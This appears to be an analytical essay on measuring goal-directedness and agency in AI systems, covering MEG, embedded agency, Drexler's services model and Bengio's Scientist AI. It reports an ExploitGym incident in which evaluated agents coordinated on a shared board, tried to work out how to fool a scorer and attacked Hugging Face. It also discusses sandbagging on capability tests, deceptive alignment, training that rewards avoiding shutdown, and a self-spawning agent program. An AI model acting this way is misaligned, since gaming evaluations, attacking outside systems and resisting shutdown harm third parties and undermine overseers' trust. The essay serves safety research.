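Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of them, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The result also favoured an agent, by about 98,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. An inefficient journey can therefore be stronger evidence of a goal than a perfect one, if the goal is hard enough to reach.

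In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course to the green one. A device was about a trillion times more likely than an agent when the team considered only agents that never change their goal. Once the team allowed agents to switch goals, an agent became hundreds of trillions of times more likely than a device. Either ratio would look conclusive on its own, but the answer depends on which hypotheses the observer includes, and a safety team studying an unfamiliar AI would not know which ones it had left out.

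The comparison also depends on the observer's computing power. If running time doesn't matter, the device family includes a program that works out what any given agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of that program, so the observer has little reason to talk about goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

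### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which doesn't need a list of devices. MEG compares how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does.

The calculation starts from a set of choices and a candidate utility function. For each level of success that a system could have, one finds the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so as to assume nothing else about the system. In the simplest cases this policy picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is a number that says how reliably the system serves the goal. One then chooses the β that best predicts the system. In bits,

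MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log₂ p_β(choice) − log₂(1/k) ) ]

where the sum runs over the choices, p_β is the probability that the policy gives to the option the system actually takes, k is the number of options, and E is the average over the system's behaviour.

Suppose a system makes ten choices between two options, and takes the one that serves the goal 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that option a probability of 0.9. Each choice then contributes

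0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531

so the total is about 5.3 bits. An observer who predicted the goal-serving option with a probability of 0.99 would get only about 3.2 bits, because the occasional mistakes would be very surprising. A system that never made a mistake would score 10 bits, the maximum for ten such choices, and one that chose at random would score 0. A score of 5.3 bits means that the goal typically makes the system's behaviour about 40 times more probable than chance does.

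These figures assume that the observer knows how often the system serves the goal. If the observer had to estimate this from only ten choices, a system that chose by coin toss and happened to pick the right option seven times would appear to score 1.2 bits.

Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. A system that avoids the goal 90% of the time also scores 5.3 bits, because its results are just as far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making such scores negative if one wants to separate pursuit from avoidance. Either way, MEG handles avoidance better than Legg and Hutter's measure, which can rank a skilled avoider of reward below a broken robot.

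However, MEG compares a goal only with chance, so simple machines can score highly. A thermostat that correctly switches the heater on or off ten times scores the full 10 bits, although the rule "heat when cold" predicts its behaviour just as well. Orseau and colleagues' method would count that rule against the agent hypothesis. A safety team that wanted to exclude thermostats would need to compare the goal with both chance and simple rules, or measure how hard the goal is to achieve.

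MEG does partly reflect how difficult a goal is. In one experiment, agents crossed a small windy grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The team enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and found the best policy for each version. These policies scored lower as the goal got easier, because doing well at an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the team searched for the utility function that best predicted the agents' behaviour. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares described their behaviour better than the full goal did.

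### What the observer decides to measure

The problem of the twitching robot recurs if the candidate goals include the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Kosoy avoids this by penalising complicated goals, while MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over other variables, such as where the robot ends up. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore reveal little, since the text is the model's action. One would have to measure how goal-directed the model is toward something the text affects, such as whether a user changes their mind.

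A system's MEG score may be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable its goal concerns. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

The score also covers only the situations the system meets. The maze agent that looks for red things has the same score for "reach the door" as the one that looks for doors, as long as every door they meet is red. A deceptively aligned system would be a much more serious example, because "it wants to help its users" might be the best predictor of its behaviour for years.

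One of the paper's theorems helps somewhat with detecting distant goals. Suppose a system's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world. Then the system must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state, for some utility function, as it is toward next week's. Observers can therefore sometimes find evidence of a long plan before it finishes. But they need a sufficiently complete record of tomorrow's state, which is feasible for a mouse in a grid and much harder for an AI system with internet access.

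### Where the agent ends

All these calculations treat the system as separate from its environment, with observations going in and actions coming out. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare this to playing a video game. The player is outside the game, is far more complicated than anything in it, and affects it only through the controller. A real agent is part of the world it acts on and is smaller than that world. The world can damage the agent's parts, and the agent can alter them itself.

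Even the idea of an option becomes difficult for an embedded agent. Suppose a robot can take $5 or $10, and can prove from its own program that it will take the $10. In ordinary logic, any "if" statement with a false first half is true, so "if I take the $5, I will get a million dollars" and "if I take the $5, I will get nothing" are both true. An observer outside the robot can list the two options and compare them, as MEG does, but that list comes from the observer.

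Goal-directedness scores also depend on where the observer draws the agent's boundary. MacDermott and colleagues note that if an agent takes an instruction as part of its input, one has to include the instruction among the goal variables to see how goal-directed the agent is. Suppose a dispatcher tells a delivery robot ten times to go to a randomly chosen dock, left or right, and the robot obeys 90% of the time. For the goal "parcels at the left dock" it scores 0 bits, because it goes left half the time. For the goal "parcels at the dock named in the instruction" it scores 5.3 bits. If an observer treats the robot and dispatcher as one system and watches only where the parcels go, that system looks random.

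In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They start from four conditions, taken largely from earlier work in philosophy: an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a commitment the observer makes, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

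They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of a learning program might likewise enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having the goal of keeping it at 20°. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives a different action for each input adapts in the sense that its actions vary, although the rule itself stays the same.

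These are good examples, though Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they give no formal proof. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong, because some frames predict far better than others. A boundary around the thermostat and half of a nearby chair would be a legitimate choice, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the temperature. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing frames. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has such rules for agency, so two teams that chose different boundaries couldn't yet check whether their results agreed.

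### Whether the measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively at all. Besides the mouse and stone examples, they give two reasons why looking for goals inside a system may fail. Different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may not work on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse looks for something yellow without being aware that it is looking for cheese.

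They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the networks sorted data points into classes and had no environment to steer. The classifiers also had to work from raw weights, whereas the researchers who found plans in the Sokoban networks read a network's activity while it was solving a level.

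The best reply to the general claim is that a measure can be objective even though someone had to choose what to measure. Two observers who agree on the choices, the utility function and the situations will calculate the same MEG score, and they can test it on behaviour that neither has seen. The mouse with no cheese is consistent with this reply, because 0 is the right score when nothing the mouse does could be evidence about cheese. If a second mouse is added, an observer can still calculate the first mouse's score by treating the second mouse's current habits as part of the environment, but the score then holds only while those habits last.

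Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They say they are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings. They would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents. Such simulations are useful, but a safety team watching one would still have to predict what an agent will do next, and attributing a goal to the agent is one way to do that.

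### Willingness and ability

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. In *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish these cases. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method first estimates a model's relevant capabilities in controlled environments, then computes the best behaviour possible with those capabilities and compares it with what the model does.

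Suppose random behaviour earns 20 points on a task. One model is capable of earning 80 but earns 65, so it achieves 45 of the 60 points it could have gained over chance, or 75%. A weaker model can earn only 50 and does, so it achieves 100% of its possible gain. The weaker model is therefore more goal-directed, even though it performs worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found goal-directedness in language models to be measurably distinct from performance and to generalise across tasks.

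The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can when its capabilities are tested. If the first model performed below its ability on those tests too, the estimate of what it could earn would be only 65, and it would appear fully goal-directed. A system that deliberately hid its abilities would be the hardest case for this measure and among the most important to detect.

### A language model in a maze

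Arghal and colleagues tested both how a model behaves and what it represents internally. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move across a grid to a goal square one step at a time. The model saw the whole grid as text. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times, and the grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. All its moves were optimal in open grids, and 66.6% were in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

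The team then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. In another version, the key was useless because there was no door. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal "reach the goal square" predicts most of the model's moves, but "reach the goal square, and perhaps collect keys" predicts them better, even though nobody had asked for the second goal.

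To see how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began its written reasoning. The classifier was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. Averaged across conditions, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate.

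Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the errors came from the model's imprecise map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This distinction is sensible, and one cannot draw it from behaviour alone. But the figure is hard to interpret by itself, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good, so a wrong move can fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid somewhat better than the decoded one. When the team allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the moves fitted the decoded grid better than the true one, but allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as right.

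A second classifier predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the written reasoning and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the earlier activity, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The earlier activity gave more accurate predictions for sequences of five or more moves. The decoded map was also more accurate before the reasoning, at about 75% compared with 60% afterwards. The model may shift during its reasoning from representing the whole grid to choosing the next step, so someone who examined only the later activity could underestimate how far ahead it had planned.

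To check whether the model uses this information, the team replaced the activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions the classifiers had read, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the team replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the model gave its move. Researchers could redirect a Sokoban network by editing its plan, but nobody has yet done the same with the map or plan decoded from this language model.

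## Proposals that do not start from the agent

The language model in the maze headed for the goal square because Arghal and colleagues told it to. Some researchers think AI systems normally pursue goals that people give them in this way, and that theories of alignment go wrong when they treat every capable system as an agent with its own goals.

### Intelligence as a collection of services

Eric Drexler set out this view at length in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, advanced AI consists of many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources and time. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might help people develop new services. Together they could do everything people might want from a superintelligent machine, without any one system pursuing a goal across all of them.

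He gives his present argument in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that fails to reproduce leaves nothing behind, so every animal ability exists because it helped animals survive and reproduce. AI developers instead keep the weights that reduce errors on training tasks and the designs that learn efficiently, and they reuse good ideas from systems they have abandoned. Nothing in this process directly rewards a system for continuing to exist.

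Drexler infers that much of what organisms need is optional for AI. A program doesn't have to reproduce or modify itself, because people can copy and update it. It can also sit inactive on a disk for a year, while an animal has to act to survive. Goals are optional too. They organise an animal's behaviour, but in an AI system they are learned patterns that a prompt may or may not activate. Drexler calls this "responsive agency".

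Even learning from experience doesn't require a lasting individual. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots that pool what they have learned every night. When one finds a blocked road, all of them have that information by morning, and the company loses very little knowledge if it then scraps the robot that found the blockage. The fleet can keep what it learns without any robot having a reason to protect itself.

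According to one argument, capable systems will pursue convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy and surviving. Drexler accepts this argument for systems that act on final goals, but objects to applying it to every intelligent system. In a separate comment, he calls models of rational agents anthropomorphic because their inventors meant them as idealised models of people.

Drexler also grants that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways and even try to preserve themselves. Language models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive and gain power, and can imitate them. He thinks this behaviour depends on training and design, and is therefore easier to change than a drive that organises the whole system.

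The distinction is useful but less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a robot earns a point for each training task it completes, and in 5 of every 100 tasks someone tries to switch it off before it finishes. A robot that allows this scores 95, and one that avoids being switched off scores 100. Training then favours avoiding shutdown, although nobody included survival in the objective. The developers could remove the incentive by also giving a point for each interrupted task, which supports Drexler's claim that the behaviour is contingent, but they would have to notice the problem first.

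Drexler himself compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. His main worry is the systems he expects developers to produce, which will be extremely good at giving people what they appear to want. Social media algorithms already do this when they maximise engagement and leave users addicted or polarised. These harms are real, but a theory that groups them with loss of control has trouble with the test of exclusion, because the remedies differ.

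For large projects, Drexler proposes organising AI much as people organise companies. Some models would draft plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, other systems would carry out parts of it with limited authority and budgets, and still others would monitor the results. Drexler says this reduces some risks and leaves others unaddressed. It would work badly if the models drafting plans and the models checking them missed the same problems, or cooperated against the people choosing. He thinks people who reject the approach too readily assume that all capable systems will cooperate with each other.

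### Taking agency apart

Drexler's organisation chart is one way to divide up the work of an agent. Someone who makes a cup of tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, can plan the steps, and has hands to carry them out. A person has all four of these things, but they can also exist separately.

People already divide goals, knowledge, plans and action among themselves and their tools in many ways. A driver who follows a navigation app supplies the goal and the car, and the app supplies the route. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes a treatment provides knowledge and a plan, and the patient carries out the plan. A web designer working to a brief provides nearly everything except the goal. A company, as a legal entity, has little more than a goal and relies on its board of directors for knowledge and plans.

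AI might allow a cleaner separation than people do, because a human adviser always has interests of their own. The kitchen robot, for example, could be split into a planner that only writes plans and an arm that only follows them. The owner could then read the plan "tear the cupboards off the wall" and reject it before the arm moved.

Nobody yet knows whether developers can build a strong planner with no aims of its own. It seems possible in principle, since a homeowner with no wish to steal can work out how a burglar would break in. But training might give the planner some aim that distorts its plans. Such an aim would be much worse than an ordinary bias, such as an adviser's refusal to suggest breaking the law.

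The four parts also depend on one another. A good plan often includes steps to find out more, as when the robot opens a cupboard, finds it empty and must replan. A divided system has to send that observation back to the planner and wait for a new instruction. Together, the parts can form an agent even if none is one separately, and if nobody reads the plans, the cupboards still come off the wall as before. Inspecting each part is therefore no substitute for examining the assembled system.

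### A scientist that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes agency to depend on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each a matter of degree. It proposes a "Scientist AI" with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. One component would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would try to explain what people say and do, without imitating them or trying to please them.

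The probabilities are meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose an engineer asks whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. Under a theory with a probability of 0.9, it can't, but under a rival theory with a probability of 0.1, it will half the time. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would answer 0, while one that weighed both would answer 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, a difference that would matter greatly to the engineer.

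Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system for research, and also as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This makes the proposal useful even if other people build agents. But the agent and guardrail together do act on the world, so their safety depends on the estimates being accurate for actions that a capable agent has chosen. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper presents a design and a research plan, not a finished system.

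A system that only answers questions can still affect what it predicts. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewarded it for such a forecast would teach it to make predictions that come true because it made them. Developers could avoid this reward by training only on events that its answers couldn't have influenced, but people could still use its answers to do something dangerous.

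### Dangerous answers from a system that wants nothing

Veedrac's 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is about such answers. It describes a hypothetical developer with a language model that has better intuition than any human but lacks the features people usually fear. The model has no wants, no memory between answers, and no conception of itself as a particular system in the real world. It can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time.

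A developer asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for something better, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run whatever code it returned. The model could give this answer without a hidden motive, just by recognising that language models can write simple programs and that running many of them might produce paperclips.

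In the story the developer reads the program and doesn't run it, but Veedrac considers what might have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed or placed many orders. But a sufficiently capable model might identify that its separate runs were poorly coordinated and write code to pass information between them. If every run produced ten ideas, and each idea started another run, there would be a million new runs by the sixth round. Some might improve the way the others worked, until the whole collection pursued paperclips very effectively. The underlying model would be no more capable than before and would still have no goals.

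Veedrac concludes that a system that is very good at general tasks has dangerous things within reach, whether or not it is an agent. In the discussion, Veedrac describes agenthood as mainly a way to use power, not a source of it. A dog pursues goals, but that doesn't make it dangerous. Conversely, the researchers who discovered the structure of DNA were not trying to make biological weapons possible.

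Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could recommend calling a different one. Even if the developer asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model might help invent self-replicating machines that a single bad instruction could make lethal. If the developer accepted only improvements to ordinary computers, those improvements would make it easier for someone else to build a dangerous AI.

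One reader objects that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous equipment, but the result is just a number. Veedrac replies that this answer is safe because the range of possible answers is limited. By contrast, a baseball optimised for speed might go from 40 metres per second, where it has about 116 joules of energy, to nine-tenths of the speed of light, where it would have the energy of four million tonnes of TNT. The danger therefore depends on both how hard something optimises and how many kinds of option are available to it.

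Another reader objects to separating planning from execution, because an agent has to keep thinking while it acts. Veedrac answers that the model in the story does produce its actions step by step, but that being able to think of a good next action is still different from taking it. This distinction seems right for the model but is harder to maintain when explaining the danger, because the program in the story does no harm until someone runs it, and once it is running there is an agent.

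*Agents are dangerous* takes the opposing side, arguing that agents are more likely to be dangerous than optimisation in general because their search is general-purpose and limited only by their model of the world. It adds that agents may increase their own optimisation power. Both claims are compatible with Veedrac's story, in which the collection of programs becomes far more dangerous as it starts to coordinate and improve itself.

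The weakest part of the story is its account of where the optimality comes from. Training made the model good at predicting ordinary text, and Veedrac says it was pure coincidence that a self-improving agent is a very good answer to the question about paperclips. The model also produces the program partly because it is predicting what a helpful, intelligent agent would write, as in Drexler's point about imitation. So the story doesn't fully separate optimality from agency. It does show that a safety team could correctly conclude that a model has no goals and still miss the danger in the software that uses its answers.

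### Whether agency is a natural kind

The story also leaves it unclear where the agent is, since the same model is part of an agent only while the program runs. In *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026), SJ Beard argues that agency is a description people construct and not a basic feature of the world. Beard uses "natural kind" to mean a category that reflects how things are, with a clear boundary or a clear property that its members have to some extent. Beard models the argument on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, which holds that questions about whether someone is the same person are really about other facts. Similarly, Beard thinks that questions about a system's agency are really about how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" summarises those facts well when applied to people but may mislead about AI.

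Beard mainly argues against the assumption that a true agent maximises utility and that every other agent is an imperfect version on the way to becoming one. Money-pump arguments don't establish this, because someone who can't rank two options, such as the jobs in Paris and Rome discussed earlier, can still adopt a policy of refusing the trades that would exploit them.

Such policies may make less difference in the long run than Beard suggests. Readers of *There are no coherence theorems* point out that an agent which never accepts anything worse than an option it has turned down becomes more constrained with every choice. After enough varied choices, it has to act as though its preferences were complete. The author agrees, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen. The policy also uses memory, because the agent has to keep track of what it has turned down.

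Beard also worries that people's ideas about agency affect how they behave. Someone who meditates to let go of striving will respond to others differently from someone who believes that only well-designed incentives stop people murdering their neighbours. If AI systems learn from texts that describe AI as a relentless maximiser, or if developers train them on that assumption, this could help to make them that way. Beard contrasts this with uranium, which does not change with how people think of it. The physicist Leo Szilard reportedly told Manhattan Project workers to think of enriched uranium as a mule trying to kick them, which made them more careful.

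This mechanism is plausible, but how strong it is remains an empirical question. It gives people a reason to be careful about what they write and train on, but not a reason to think the description is false.

Two readers defend the concept of agency against Beard. One argues that if agency is useful in science, it is as legitimate a category as many in biology, and that Beard hasn't said what higher standard it fails. He adds that utility maximisation isn't central to agency, since theories such as active inference describe agents without it. The other thinks evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept for anything that moves, senses and manipulates its surroundings, though he agrees that real agents are loose collections of learned habits. A third reader supports Beard by listing senses of "agent" from computing, ethics, finance and psychology, and noting that something can be an agent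 in one sense but not another.

A concept can be useful without being a natural kind. Gardeners find the concept "weed" useful, although no botanical property separates weeds from other plants and nobody would expect to prove theorems about weeds. If agency is like that, it might still help a safety team decide what to look out for, even if it does poorly on the test of proof. The results on recovering world models suggest that agency does better on that test than "weed" would, but they depend on defining an agent by its success at specified goals, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning.

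Kosoy, who defines agency as optimisation plus learning, gives a different defence. In response to Shah's criticism of coherence arguments, she says the arguments were meant to show which mathematics fits a system assumed to be goal-directed, not that every advanced system will be goal-directed. She thinks alignment has always been about goal-directed systems. She considers them both the main source of AI risk and the most straightforward solution, because powerful agents with the goals people want could protect people from other AI systems. She adds that people want AI to achieve goals for them, and that stopping a system with bad goals is itself a goal. She asks critics what they would propose instead.

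Beard agrees that systems with bad goals are worth worrying about, but replies that this doesn't show what future systems will be like. It may also be possible to align a system without directing it toward a goal. People keep institutions in order with vague mission statements, checks and balances, and social norms. Beard admits to having no worked-out proposal for doing the same with AI.

Kosoy's argument about what a theory should cover is the more convincing one in this exchange, because a theory of goal-directed systems is worth having if even a few dangerous systems are goal-directed. But this doesn't show that the theory describes current language models, or that a safety team should assume a system has a goal before looking for evidence of one. Kosoy also assumes that protection requires agents, which Drexler denies.

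### Whether companies will build agents anyway

Even if agency is optional, developers may choose it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers it an open question whether a sufficiently capable AI system has to be an agent. But he thinks people will probably build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. He notes that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but developers can place one in software that takes a user's objective, has the model write a plan, carries it out automatically and updates it in response to what happens. This resembles the arrangement in Veedrac's story, except that nobody has to decide whether to run each program.

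*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) holds that agency can give AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack, and that this carries great promise and great risk. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* accepts that, on Drexler's model, advanced AI need not be agentic by default, but says there may be pressures towards agency.

The pressure is stronger when human decisions slow the work down more. Suppose an AI system builds a website in 50 one-minute steps, and a person takes five minutes to approve a step. Approving every step makes the job take 300 minutes instead of 50, so a company that dropped the approvals would finish six times as fast. If the person approves only the three steps that could do serious damage, the job takes 65 minutes, and many customers would accept the delay. But someone has to know in advance which three steps those are. The system also has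 to handle any surprises in the other 47 by itself, which requires some of the flexibility on Ngo's list.

Beard thinks that arguments from market incentives are incomplete. Companies also depend on cooperation, status and habit, and people often act against their financial interests. Beard claims only that this makes the outcome harder to predict, not that it makes it safer. This is a fair reason not to treat agents as inevitable, though developers have already built many of them.

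Drexler argues that people who think capable AI is inherently dangerous have to show that dangerous agency arises in every sufficiently capable system, whereas he only has to show that some ways of building such systems avoid it. He is right about what is possible, but that is not enough to predict what will happen when many developers are free to choose. Suppose 20 companies can each build very capable AI, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to bounded services. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one builds an unbounded agent is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

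Drexler could answer that the other companies' services would help people contain that agent, since he expects highly capable AI to assist with AI safety. This would be a strong reply if the services could find and stop an agent about as quickly as it could act. But the five minutes a person needs to approve a step would be a disadvantage in defence as well as in business, unless people had decided beforehand which defensive steps the services could take without asking.

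## A language model judged by each concept

The services Drexler recommends and the agents he wants to avoid could run on the same language model. Whether that model optimises, learns or acts as an agent depends on how people use it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the model answers prompts. Developers can also run the fixed model in a loop, where software calls it repeatedly, lets it use tools, and feeds the results and the model's own notes back to it.

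Levine describes the first stage of training as reducing the model's average surprise at the next word. Suppose that in human writing "the cup is in the" continues with "cupboard" 75% of the time and "sink" 25% of the time. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit whichever word follows. The best possible prediction has an average surprise of about 0.81 bits, so training can remove at most 0.19 bits. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and reward it for solving maths and coding problems.

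The table applies six concepts to the training run, the single answer and the loop. If a cell names a source, the verdict comes from that source. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Concept | Training run | Fixed model, one prompt | Model with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a small target despite disturbances | Yes. If someone slightly alters the weights partway, training usually brings the error down again. | Mostly no. The model gives an answer, and nothing checks whether it worked. | Yes, if it sees its results. It can notice a failed step and try another. |
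| Search for a represented objective | Yes. Gradient descent searches for weights that score well (Hubinger and colleagues). | Sometimes. It may hold two rhymes ready and pick one, or write out several plans. | Yes, if it compares attempts using a test. Part of the search is then outside the network. |
| Success across many environments | Hard to apply. The same method trains many kinds of network, but it acts only on weights. | Partly. It answers many kinds of question but never sees what follows. | To a degree. It does better on software than on work that needs judgement. |
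| Learning which environment it is in | Yes. The weights come to fit whatever data the developers supply. | Yes, but only until the prompt and answer end. | Yes. Saved notes can carry over to later runs. |
| Using world knowledge toward a goal | No. Gradient descent has no self-awareness and considers no long plans (Ngo). | Partly. It can write a plan, but someone else has to carry it out. | Yes. It can plan, act and revise the plan. |
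| Behaviour best predicted by a goal | No. The update formula already predicts every step. | Weakly. Language models are not particularly agentic on their own (Tarsney). | Increasingly (Levine). |

On the last row, Levine agrees that calculators and compilers have no goals. But he observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

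In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

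Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most were far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They warn that these analyses contained errors they may not have caught.

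ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out what the hidden strings must be, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the string improperly. They hoped data held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

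### Learning with fixed weights

A model with fixed weights can still pick up a pattern from the text it is reading and use it for the rest of that text. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose a document is in an invented language where "tal" always follows "zib". A fixed rule could predict "tal" with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after the pair has appeared n times. The probability starts at 1/2 and reaches 9/10 after eight occurrences. A language model need not follow this exact rule.

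Someone who already knew the language would never be surprised, so all of the rule's surprise counts as regret. The total regret after n occurrences is log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 3.2 bits after 8 and 6.6 bits after 99. Regret per occurrence falls from 0.40 to 0.07 bits and keeps falling, as Kosoy's definition of learning requires.

However, suppose this language appears in 1,000 separate conversations, with eight occurrences in each. The model starts from 1/2 every time, so its total regret is about 3,170 bits, and its regret per occurrence never falls below about 0.40. If the surrounding software saved a running count across conversations, the total would be about 13 bits. So the fixed model learns only within each conversation, but with the saved count it would also learn from one conversation to the next.

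The Hugging Face incident provides some recent evidence of this kind of learning outside artificial tasks. OpenAI was evaluating these models, so their weights presumably stayed fixed, yet the agents' habits changed over a few days. On 10 July one agent found the main list of messages too crowded and created an inbox for replies. Another agent later examined such an inbox and created its own, which collected 124 entries.

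The agents also learned about one of Kosoy's traps. One of them urged another to force its workspace to restart, even though this might end its run for good. The volunteer never reported back, and over the next ten minutes other agents posted warnings not to repeat the test. The group lost one member but learned something that no agent could have learned by trying it alone. The agents also drew some false conclusions. For example, one predicted the next wave of restarts from the gap between two earlier waves, but no restarts came at that time.

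A restart wiped an agent's recent memory but left its messages on the board. So some of what the agents had learned was stored on the board, outside both the network's weights and the text any one agent was currently reading. Someone who tested the model with a single prompt would not find it.

### Where the optimiser is

During training, the optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Levine, like Hubinger and colleagues, warns that the finished model may not pursue what training rewarded. The agents' interest in the scorer doesn't show that they were an exception, because OpenAI had also given them the task of passing the test. Training may have made them want high scores in general, or they may have been pursuing this task by any means available.

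After training, much of the optimisation can happen in the loop. Suppose a model repairs a faulty program correctly in 30% of attempts. If the software tests each repair and lets the model try up to ten times, the chance of a correct repair is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, provided the attempts are independent and the test is reliable. The model is no better at repairs, but the loop performs selection in Demski's sense, and its objective is to pass the test.

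Now suppose the task is impossible, and one attempt in ten fools the test by accident. After up to ten attempts, the chance of ending with a false pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though nothing in the loop is trying to cheat. Many of the ExploitGym agents went much further and reasoned at length about how to fool the scorer. But the example shows why impossible tasks are a hazard for any system that keeps trying until it passes, and why a safety team can't assess such a system by examining only the network.

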